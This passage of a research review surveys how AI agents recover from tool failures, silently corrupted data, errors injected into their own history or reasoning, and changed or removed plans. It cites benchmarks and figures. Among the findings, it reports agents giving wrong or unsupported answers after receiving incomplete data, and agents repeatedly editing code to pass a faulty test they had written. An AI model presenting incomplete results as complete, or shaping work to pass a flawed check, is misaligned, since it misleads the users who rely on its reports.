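Zhu and colleagues also argue that as models get larger, they improve much more on undisturbed tasks than at recovery. In their fit, a tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model's network) is associated with 17.9 more points of success on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 more points of recovery.

The evidence for this is thin. The fit uses six open-weight models from four developers, and the models differ in much more than size. The best check compares two models from the same generation, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-397B. The larger has eleven times as many parameters, but its success rate across two sets of undisturbed runs was only 3.5 points higher on average. Its recovery rate was 3.2 points higher with the warning and almost identical without it. Most of the 17.9-point trend must therefore come from other differences between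 the developers' models, and size may explain little of it.

Recovery scores also have less room to show improvement because they average already high rates for temporary errors with rates close to zero for silent failures. Adding a few lines to the prompt raised Claude's average recovery rate by about 22 points, more than four times the gain the fit associates with a tenfold increase in model size. Low recovery scores therefore partly reflect what the prompt led the models to do.

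### Replacing a tool or finding a new route

ToolMaze gives the best evidence on whether agents can do more than replace a broken tool. After permanent, explicit tool failures and without the warning, the nine models recovered on average in 57% of tasks where they could substitute another tool, but in only 23% of tasks that required a separate route. In chain tasks, they stopped correctly 12% of the time.

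Separate-route tasks aren't harder in general. Claude completed 79% of them when undisturbed, compared with 81% of substitute tasks. After a temporary error that a retry could fix, it recovered more often in separate-route tasks (75% against 65%). The difficulty seems to lie in changing routes, which can mean abandoning working tools because the series they belong to no longer works. Replacing one tool is closer to what the repair program IPyHOPPER tries first, before it revises a larger part of the plan.

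An earlier benchmark, *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), found similar weaknesses in older models. It gave agents 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. Every question had at least two solutions, one using a single function and another combining several. The benchmark disabled the first function an agent tried and told the agent to try a different one.

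| Model | Undisturbed | First function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Much of the difficulty was in finding the alternative. Agents had to search for functions, and in 53 to 66% of failed runs the right one never appeared in the results. When Qwen received only the three relevant functions, disabling one made little difference. Unlike in ToolMaze, the number of calls in the backup solution didn't affect difficulty, perhaps because no solution took more than three steps. Larger models within the same family were generally more accurate but no better at withstanding the loss of a function.

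When the available functions couldn't answer the question, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 tended to continue until it ran out of turns.

### Wrong data that looks valid

An agent that fails after receiving false data may have missed the problem, or noticed it and responded badly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents noticed the problem, using 24 tasks and three pairs of models, each with a reasoning version and an ordinary one. The silent fault changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

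Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with silent corruption. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of undisturbed runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

Silent corruption had little effect on recovery, which the study measured by comparing the environment's final state with that of an undisturbed run. The states matched in 60.4% of corrupted runs, close to the 63.3% for pairs of undisturbed runs. Only the loss of a tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. This measure can miss some harm from corruption, because a wrong value that an agent only reads can mislead the user without changing any file or booking.

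After a fault, the reasoning models were 10.4 percentage points more likely than their counterparts to change their next action and 9.3 points less likely to treat the result as a problem. They were no more likely to recover. Kraishan calls a change in the next action "replanning", but it could equally be a small repair or another attempt at the same step.

Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents told the user when faults occurred. They gave four models 30 tasks involving real files and databases and injected nine types of fault. One agent received only half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 38.3% of runs in which a tool was set to return incomplete data. When the system refused access to a file, agents admitted failure or gave no result 78.1% of the time.

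To check whether the content of the tool's response caused the false answers, the researchers varied it while keeping the fault at the same step. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

Instructing an agent to be careful helps only if the agent can notice that something is wrong. Telling agents to report missing data and never invent values reduced the overall rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but when the data was incomplete, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. In Kraishan's experiment, asking two Claude models to check every result also made no clear difference. ToolMaze's warning may have worked better because its false data contained visible contradictions, whereas half a sales table can look complete.

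### Does announcing a silent fault restore recovery?

If agents fail only because they don't notice silent faults, they should recover once told about them, as they do with explicit faults. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested this with a program that checks each tool result against rules learned from undisturbed runs of other tasks. For example, a rule might require that a price be positive or that the city in the answer match the city in the question. When a result breaks a rule, the program adds a notice that names the problem and lists available tools that might help. The agent can ignore the notice.

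The main test used 80 separate-route and mixed tasks from ToolMaze, all with silent faults. Four DeepSeek and Qwen models completed 10.9% of the tasks without notices and 28.1% with notices. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, improved from 5 completed tasks to 20. All the agents already had ToolMaze's warning in their prompts, so the notices improved completion beyond any effect of that warning.

In a further experiment, notices that announced the fault without the list of tools had no measurable benefit, and restoring the list raised success by 11.4 points. The agent already had access to every tool on the list, but the list narrowed its search for alternatives to a few named tools. A general warning with the list worked about as well as one that described the exact problem, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points.

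Even with the list, agents probably did worse than they would have after an explicit failure. The list raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 16% to 29%, or from 18% to 38% when the model could reason at length first. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the same model completed 49% of separate-route and mixed tasks after explicit failures. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings.

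The monitor can also flag only the faults its rules detect. It caught just under half of the faults modelled on real incidents, and its notices didn't improve the agents' success rate on those tasks. Agents completed about two-thirds of them without notices, so there was less room for improvement.

### When the environment itself changes

In *STT-Arena*, Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 227 tasks in which the state of the environment actually changes partway through. An event such as a price change, an expired deadline or a closed route makes the original plan fail. They checked this by working out a plan for the unchanged environment and confirming that it no longer reached the goal after the change. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent then has to recognise this and tell the user.

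Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.4%. All four models that were also tested without the events scored higher without them, so the events account for at least some of the difficulty. Models coped fairly well when resources moved, but poorly when one failure caused others or when a handover between places went wrong. A model with only 4 billion parameters reached 27% after training on corrected runs, which suggests that lack of practice partly explains the low scores.

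Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring mistakes. Agents kept following the old plan after the situation had changed, often calling the same tools with similar requests. They misread the cause of a failure, for example by treating a new regulation as a technical fault. They also made sensible changes without checking whether these had solved the whole problem. Continuing with an outdated plan isn't clear evidence that an agent holds a plan, because an agent choosing one step at a time would do the same if it hadn't noticed the change.

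### Retries, substitutions and new routes

Agents sometimes repeat a failed action, but they rarely keep retrying it in the studies that have counted retries. Kraishan found that agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of runs after a fault. Most of these calls had different inputs, and three or more identical calls in a row occurred in at most 1.8% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues found that agents retried a visibly failing call three or more times in 129 of 1,535 runs with permanent faults (8%).

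Many smaller models retry too rarely. Woo and colleagues found that, after a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Repeating the error in a new user message, with advice on what to do next, raised success on ToolMaze's explicit failures by 10.5 to 14.2 points, depending on model size.

Agents are better at replacing one tool than at finding a different way to do the task. Even after a notice from Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor, they switched to a listed substitute only 48.6% of the time, used some other tool 33.5%, retried 14.0% and made no further call 3.9%. Over 70% of the runs with notices still failed, so switching tools often wasn't enough to finish the task. These results may not hold for the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was used in these experiments only as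 a grader.

None of the experiments compares an agent's plan before and after the fault, so they can't distinguish plan repair from replanning. They also test anticipation poorly, because the agent usually learns about a fault only when it calls the broken tool and has to change its next action anyway. An experimenter could instead tell the agent, while it is still cleaning the sales data, that the translation service has closed and has no replacement. An agent that looks ahead might then collect only reviews already written in English, two steps before it would have needed the service.

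## What happens when errors are placed in the agent's own history or reasoning?

Models that answer without reasoning first tend to carry forward an error in their history, and they make more errors after seeing it. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, usually recover from one wrong step but often fail when a whole line of thought is wrong or irrelevant. To recover, a model has to notice the error and then correct it. Models can often spot an error when asked about it, and fix it when it is pointed out, yet continue past the same error when working alone. Most of the evidence comes from sums and maths problems, which test accuracy more than planning.

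### How errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a running-sum task in which the model is told which word's number to add next, so it doesn't have to plan. To find out why accuracy falls during a long run, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is right, the length of the context is a cause. If it drops further as the share of wrong answers rises, the model is also reacting to its own apparent mistakes, which they call self-conditioning.

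Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a fully correct history, and that it fell further as they added errors to the history. Larger models overcame the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse as the error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors lower accuracy because of the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text may predict more mistakes after a history full of them.

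By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed about the same at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues propose two causes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, may have weakened its tendency to continue the pattern of earlier text. The experimenters also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn more independently. They read the new reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

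Further tests partly support the idea that exposure to old answers affects performance. When the experimenters showed Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, it kept going longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. Telling models to check their previous total before each new step worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

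### Ignoring an error is not repairing it

Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model could therefore score perfectly on this measure while carrying an old error to the end of the task.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that a model can carry forward an error inserted into its own history. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, worked through a ledger of 400 records and numbered each one. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the number in the model's latest answer at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Without reminders,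 the model never corrected itself, although the records were available to count.

A thinking model that doesn't consult its old answers presumably avoids this problem by adding up the numbers again. That protects it from a bad total, but repairing a plan also requires keeping the work that the error didn't affect. If the agent writing the twelve-step report ignored its record after a wrong currency conversion, it would avoid the bad figures but lose track of which reviews it had translated.

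The two experiments test arithmetic and keeping track of a value. Neither tests whether a model has a plan, because the experimenter always supplies the next word or record. The results still matter for planning experiments, since an agent with a good plan could fail through self-conditioning alone.

Studies of longer conversations suggest that the problem extends beyond artificial tasks. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) used GPT-4o to classify the causes of wrong final answers, and GPT-4o attributed more than 70 to 90% of them to the tested model's previous responses. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), users revised details such as dates and budgets over several turns. Models did better with a prepared conversation than with one containing their own replies, and nearly all of the gain remained when the history contained only the user's messages. The models' own summaries had kept outdated values.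 *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes the same tendency to repeat mistakes when a user doesn't correct them.

Sinha and colleagues also made a rough estimate for agents by searching annotated records of failed runs for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They found something similar to self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge objectively which steps were correct in such tasks.

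### Starting from another agent's failure

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) tests agents on realistic work that has already gone wrong. Letta, which develops memory systems for agents, had the small model GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands into a computer. Letta then had stronger models take over the failed runs from where each had ended.

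The five stronger models solved an average of 26.3% of the original tasks, but only 11.2% after taking over a failed run. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place, with 34.8% on the original tasks, to third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery after scoring only 20.2% on the original tasks. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving a task afresh, and the horizon formula with repair allows for this. But with only five models and such low scores, a few tasks could have changed the order.

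The fall in the average probably exaggerates the damage, because Letta kept only tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed, which would have removed some of the easier ones. Comparing three starting conditions avoids this problem. Agents did best when they inherited only the files and other leftovers of the failed run, worse when they also received a summary of its actions, and worst when they received the full list of actions.

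The record therefore hurt these agents' performance, even though they could have used it to avoid approaches that had already failed. They may have continued along the failed route, as in self-conditioning, or the extra text may have distracted them. Final scores can't distinguish these explanations or show which parts of the inherited work an agent kept. The mistakes also came from another model, so the benchmark doesn't show how well agents recover from their own.

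### The point of no return

Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, examined failed runs of a travel-planning task to find when an error became unavoidable and when it could first be seen. The first point may come long before the second. The PIVOT method makes an agent state a plan, compare it with what happens and rewrite the run from the earliest faulty step.

The researchers looked for visible errors with a program that compared the itinerary with the user's request and the tool results. It found a conflict in 27 of 112 failed runs. In all 27, the agent had retrieved the correct value but wrote a wrong one while assembling the final itinerary.

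One study used a "resumption probe" to find where errors became unavoidable. The probe kept the first k steps of a run unchanged, including the tool results, and had a fixed model finish the task without feedback. If that model could still meet the requirement that the original run violated, the error was still avoidable after step k. The last k at which this worked marked the point of no return.

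Suppose the finished report leaves out every complaint about delivery. At B1 the agent has only collected the reviews, and at B2 it has filtered them. If a new model can still include the complaints when it takes over at B1 but not at B2, the filtering made the error irreversible. The manager would see nothing wrong until the report arrived.

The probe located the point of no return in 20 cases. It was in the middle of the run in 14, at the first step in four and at the last step in two. Correcting the final itinerary would therefore often have come too late. The exact positions are uncertain, because a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 to finish the run agreed with the majority result to within one step in only 63% of cases. The point of no return also depends on which model takes over, since a more capable one might rescue a run from a later step.

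These results are more relevant to planning than the running-sum results, because the agent chose its own steps and its early choices limited its later ones. But a point of no return doesn't prove that the agent had a plan. The model that took over received only the record and the tools, so whatever trapped it must have been in the record or missing from it. The record might have committed the agent to a route, or the agent might have failed to search for something it would need later. An agent choosing one step at a time could become trapped in either of these ways.

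Zhang and colleagues also compared repairing the work already done with replanning from the user's request. Given the same diagnosis of what went wrong, agents that repaired scored 5.6 points higher than agents that replanned. This shows that the earlier work was useful, but the researchers imposed both approaches, so they didn't test which one an agent would choose.

PIVOT gives particularly clear evidence about whether agents notice errors. In one condition, agents had to judge for themselves which requirements their work failed to meet. In another, the benchmark's grader listed the unmet requirements but not how to meet them. The table shows the share of shopping tasks each model got right.

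| Model | Ordinary agent | PIVOT, judging its own work | PIVOT, told what was unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8% | 20.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.8% | 37.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 43.3% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 48.3% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.8% | 55.8% | 98.3% |

The agents could correct most of their mistakes when given feedback on which requirements they had missed. The gap was smaller in travel planning, where Opus 4.6 scored 89.3% when it judged its own work and 96.2% with the grader's help. Perfect feedback is rarely available, so the last column is an upper limit.

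Agents may have missed these errors partly because they reasoned at the wrong time. In the ordinary travel-planning runs, all of the models' extended thinking happened on the first turn, while they divided up the task and chose tools. In 99.2% of cases, they wrote the final itinerary without any extended thinking. Raising the limit on thinking didn't help because the models weren't reaching the existing limit.

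### One wrong step or a whole wrong line of thought

Experimenters can also place an error inside a single chain of reasoning. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested this on nine open reasoning models, using problems that all nine had solved. The researchers cut each model's correct reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, made one of seven changes, and let the same model continue.

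| Kind of change | What the experimenters did |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Had another model write a correct next step |
| Harmless | Had another model reword all the reasoning so far |
| Noise | Inserted random characters into the latest step |
| Noise | Replaced the latest step with a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | Added a wrong step |
| Misleading | Added a false mathematical fact |
| Misleading | Replaced the latest step with the start of reasoning about another topic |

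The researchers sampled eight continuations of each altered chain and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the right answer. Most models scored nearly perfectly on most changes. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The two strongest models still got more than 99% right after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

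Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after noise or misleading text and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording that kept the content the same instead halved the normal share and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. The models seem to have copied the reworded text's more confident style and checked their work less.

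Models with a high recovery rate may still need a lot of extra reasoning to recover. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the models' reasoning 53% to 665% longer than the original. Inserting a wrong step made it only 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models, which suggests they dealt with the error quickly.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*. They first showed models four kinds of text and asked whether it was helpful: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question. Most models recognised the rambling and the irrelevant reasoning, and larger models did better, but all of them struggled to recognise wrong solutions.

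The researchers then placed the same text at the start of the model's own reasoning. Accuracy fell for every kind of text, by up to 92% of its original level. The models could identify irrelevant text when asked, but that didn't enable them to abandon it while reasoning. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of some irrelevant reasoning, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest.

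Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures after these short irrelevant openings. In 28, the model continued the irrelevant line of thought. In 29, it stopped to check its reasoning at least once, but it checked details without detecting that it was answering the wrong question. This finding is more relevant to planning than most results on chains of thought, because a model has to keep track of its goal to detect that it has left the task, which it doesn't need to do to check a calculation.

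The two studies disagree mainly because their tests differ. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step and usually left the rest of the model's own correct reasoning in place. Yang and colleagues replaced the whole opening with text written for another purpose, sometimes a complete solution ending in a wrong answer. The results are closer where the methods are most alike. When von Recum and colleagues inserted irrelevant reasoning just 10% of the way through logic problems, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems on which the models were robust by 20.5 percentage points, so the models must have been failing on at least a fifth of these problems without it.

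In the harder test, adding a similar cue, "But wait, let me think again", after wrong solutions raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but accuracy still reached at most about half its original level. Telling the models in advance to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

### Does it matter whose error it is?

A model may treat an error differently depending on who appears to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. For example, the user or the model states that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui measures the difference as

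blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3%. The models could often correct their own errors but didn't start to without the added word, which Tsui attributes to training data with few examples of correction.

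The comparison changes more than the apparent author, because the model starts a new reply after a user's error but may already have finished answering after its own. Tsui's results are also much weaker for natural errors. Models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of the mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, even when those mistakes were presented as someone else's. Errors that an experimenter invents may be much easier to notice than the ones models actually make.

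Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, instead varied which model actually wrote the opening of a solution. Either the model being tested or another model wrote it, and a third model inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point. The tested model then continued the text as if it had written all of it. The table covers five of the seven models and shows the share of school maths problems each got right.

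| Model | No error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

Who wrote the opening made a large difference only for QwQ, an early reasoning model. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ was less likely to start checking itself when the opening was in an unfamiliar style. This fits the finding that rewording a model's reasoning makes the model less cautious. R1, the other reasoning model, recovered well regardless of who wrote the opening.

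The ability of the model that continues the reasoning generally seems to matter more than which model began it. Von Recum and colleagues had models continue one another's reasoning after an intervention 30% of the way through. A later version of QwQ was robust on 97.1% of problems when it continued the smallest model's reasoning and on 99.3% when it continued its own. The smallest model scored between 65% and 68% whichever model had written the opening.

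Nearly all of these errors changed a number, an operation or a short phrase and left the solution method intact. Silver and colleagues suggest testing larger changes that lead the model to a different method, since these would show whether it can backtrack. Until then, results of this kind show how well models check calculations and read a problem carefully, but provide little evidence about whether they can revise a plan.

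### When doubt helps and when it hurts

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, used models' own errors to separate noticing an error from correcting it. Four small models without reasoning training solved maths problems and stated their confidence after every step. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in each faulty solution, giving 2,017 errors.

The models showed almost no sign of noticing the error. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more in fewer than 9% of cases for Llama and fewer than 2% for the other three models. Stated confidence would therefore have been useless as a warning, though a model might have had some internal sign of the error that it didn't express as a number.

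Theron then changed the stated confidence at the wrong step and let the model continue. Accuracy was between 3.7 and 22.5 points higher when the stated confidence was 10% than when it was 95%. The lower number led some models to reconsider, even though it didn't identify what was wrong. Most attempts still failed, so noticing the error was not the only obstacle.

Low confidence also made models abandon correct reasoning. A warning is worthwhile only if its benefit at wrong steps outweighs its harm at sound ones. If it raises accuracy by g points after a wrong step and lowers it by h points after a sound one, the share of warnings that must be justified to break even is

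h / (g + h)

For Llama, the gain was 10.2 points and the loss 13.0, so at least 56% of warnings would have to be justified for warnings to help overall. Experiments that inject only errors don't measure this loss. An agent that reconsidered everything might have an excellent recovery rate but waste much of its time and spoil good work when nothing was wrong.

### New facts in the middle of a thought

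Text inserted into a model's reasoning may also be a correction. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) changed a detail in maths problems and held back part of the specification in programming problems, then inserted the correct information partway through the model's reasoning. Without this update, the models got almost none of the altered maths problems right.

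Updates often reduced accuracy sharply, by up to 60% when they came late. The models usually noticed the new information but didn't trust it. When an update came 30% of the way through, in about 80% of the errors that followed, the model questioned whether the update was right and failed to incorporate it, even though its instructions had said that the user might send updates in this form. One model, GPT-OSS, rarely showed such doubt.

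The researchers then added a short statement, written as if by the model, saying it had confirmed that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on competition maths and programming. Sending the update as a separate user message worked better than inserting it without the statement, but slightly worse than inserting it with the statement.

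The same skepticism that helps a model reject a planted falsehood can therefore make it reject a true correction. The model may be unable to tell the two apart, because both appear without warning in its own reasoning. A model that accepted every such update would do better on this test but would be easier to mislead. If an agent keeps to its old approach after an update, experimenters have to check whether it treated the update as true before concluding that it was committed to a plan.

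Wu and colleagues also measured how much reasoning the models used, which gives some indication of whether they started again after an update. A model that discards everything when an update arrives 90% of the way through will use about 190% of the original amount of reasoning in total. With the added statement, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% on the programming problems, even after late updates, so it evidently didn't start from scratch. But some updates only added a constraint or a test case, which may have left most of the solution valid, and the amount of reasoning doesn't show which parts the model kept.

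## Does a written plan guide the agent, and what happens when it is altered or removed?

A written plan usually changes how an AI agent works, but agents often skip steps or follow their own order. Experiments in 2026 found that removing the plan hurt some models much more than others, and that deleting one phase of a good plan could do more harm than removing all of it. Agents that took over unfinished work benefited from the record of what had already happened, but most of that record wasn't a plan.

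An agent's actions can match its plan even if the agent isn't using it. The agent writing the twelve-step report would fetch the sales data before cleaning it even without a plan, because it can't clean data it doesn't have. Experimenters therefore change the plan and check whether the agent's behaviour changes too. They can remove the plan entirely, or add, delete or reorder its phases. They can also give the half-finished task to an agent that hasn't seen the earlier work.

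### Measuring compliance

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of a plan on agents that fix software bugs. The standard plan, from the SWE-agent harness, has four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. They ran GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small on 497 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro, for a total of 21,120 runs.

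A program labelled each action with its phase and gave every run three scores. Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out at least once. Order is the largest share of the phases that the agent first reached in the planned sequence. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent adds phases of its own. The overall score is their geometric mean:

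compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that navigates, patches and stops scores 2/4 for coverage, 2/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives a compliance of 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases but reproduces the bug before navigating scores 0.91. Skipping a phase lowers compliance more than misplacing one because it reduces both coverage and order.

Higher compliance with the plan didn't always go with success. Devstral and DeepSeek-R1 complied more on the bugs they fixed than on those they didn't. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on the bugs it failed to fix, although that difference could be due to chance. It tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, so its compliance partly reflected the bug's difficulty.

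### Removing and changing phases

The table summarises what happened on SWE-bench Verified when Liu and colleagues changed the standard plan. It leaves out DeepSeek-R1, whose results need a separate explanation.

| Change | What the agents did | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral and GPT-5 mini kept most of the usual phases; DeepSeek-V3 mostly navigated and patched | Fell for all three, least for Devstral and GPT-5 mini |
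| Reproduction deleted | Devstral and GPT-5 mini still reproduced many bugs | Fell for all three |
| Validation deleted | Agents still validated some patches | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 got caught up in setting up the tests | Fell for DeepSeek-V3; small drops for the others |
| Final summary added | Little change | Little change |
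| Patching moved before reproduction | Devstral still reproduced bugs first | Fell moderately for Devstral and GPT-5 mini |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more | Rose for all three |

Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. A model may treat an incomplete plan as complete and skip the missing phase, whereas without a plan it falls back on its usual way of working, which may include that phase. Devstral and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase, which is good evidence that the written plan affected what they did.

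DeepSeek-R1's failures had little to do with planning, although they appear to support the conclusion even more strongly. When the plan left out reproduction, R1 wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 tasks, and the harness eventually stopped those runs. Adding a harmless summary phase caused the same fault on 413 tasks. R1 was evidently sensitive to small changes in its prompt, so the case against incomplete plans rests on the other three models.

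Even the standard plan sometimes hurt performance. In 31 cases across the four models, an agent failed all three runs with the standard plan but fixed the bug without one. The researchers found that the plan had led agents to write a faulty test and then keep changing the code to pass it. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug, though they may have remembered the fix from training.

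### A learned routine or a sensible order?

Liu and colleagues argue that models learn a routine in training and follow it even when the plan differs. Deleting a phase from the plan is a weak test of this, because the agent can still carry out that phase without contradicting the plan. Reordering the phases is a better test, since the agent can't follow both the new order and the old one.

When the reordered plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral almost always kept the old order. It carried out nearly all the phases, but its order score averaged 0.75 on the bugs it fixed and 0.71 on the rest. An agent that always reproduced the bug before patching it would score 0.75, because three of the four phases would be in sequence. When the researchers repeated the standard plan instead, Devstral's order scores were 0.99 and 0.97.

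Something therefore outweighed the written instruction, but not necessarily a memorised routine. Reproducing a bug first helps to locate it, so an agent that chose each step on its merits might use the same order. Differences between models are better evidence of habits from training. Given the same bugs and no plan, Devstral usually wrote a test first and the DeepSeek models usually didn't, so the task alone doesn't determine the order.

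Average compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, which probably overlaps less with the models' training data. This could mean that models learned the routine from familiar tasks and follow it less on unfamiliar ones. But the bugs in SWE-bench Pro are also harder, and agents often went back and forth between navigating and patching without reaching validation. With only 31 tasks, the comparison can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

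A learned routine also makes it harder to tell whether an agent is planning. A stepwise policy trained on thousands of bug fixes could go through all four phases in order without representing any later phase, because a patch usually follows a failing test.

### Plans that agents write for themselves

In SWE-agent, the harness's designers write the plan. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had the model write its own plan and update it with a tool, and showed it the current version at every turn. They compared this with an otherwise identical harness that had no plan, tool for updating it or planning instructions.

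The plan helped weaker models fix more bugs, mainly by keeping them working long enough to try changing the code. Stronger models succeeded about as often without it, but the plan lowered their costs by reducing repeated checks after an edit. In both cases, the plan mainly affected when the agent stopped. A list could do this just by showing which items were unfinished, even if the agent never considered later items when choosing earlier steps.

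An agent can also lose its written plan when the harness shortens the context. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested this with an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, in the simulated household ALFWorld.

| What the agent kept | Success |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

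Keeping the plan didn't make up for losing the rest of the history, including what the agent had seen and done. Each figure comes from 150 runs, but Mehta and Datta no longer had the results for individual tasks, so they couldn't calculate margins of error. The small differences among the last three rows may be due to chance.

Deleting the original plan may not remove its content from the context. Mehta and Datta replayed the same runs with and without the messages in which Llama wrote its plan, and compared the model's internal values just before each action. The average difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. By then, both versions contained the agent's reasoning about its first action, which could repeat parts of the plan. An experimenter who wants to remove a plan therefore also has to look for later restatements of it. In a small test with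 Qwen3, however, the difference grew over time.

### Handing over unfinished work

Experiments can also remove a plan by giving the unfinished task to an agent that never had the plan. *ContinuityBench* (2026) interrupts an agent partway through a task, leaves the live environment unchanged, and resumes the task with no earlier record, a structured summary, or the summary and a full history of actions. The experiments used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on customer-service, app and command-line tasks. Interruption reduced average success from 41.7% to 28.0%.

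The files and services are the same whichever record the agent receives. The difference between the extreme conditions therefore measures what the record adds to the visible state:

contribution of the record = success with the full record − success with no record

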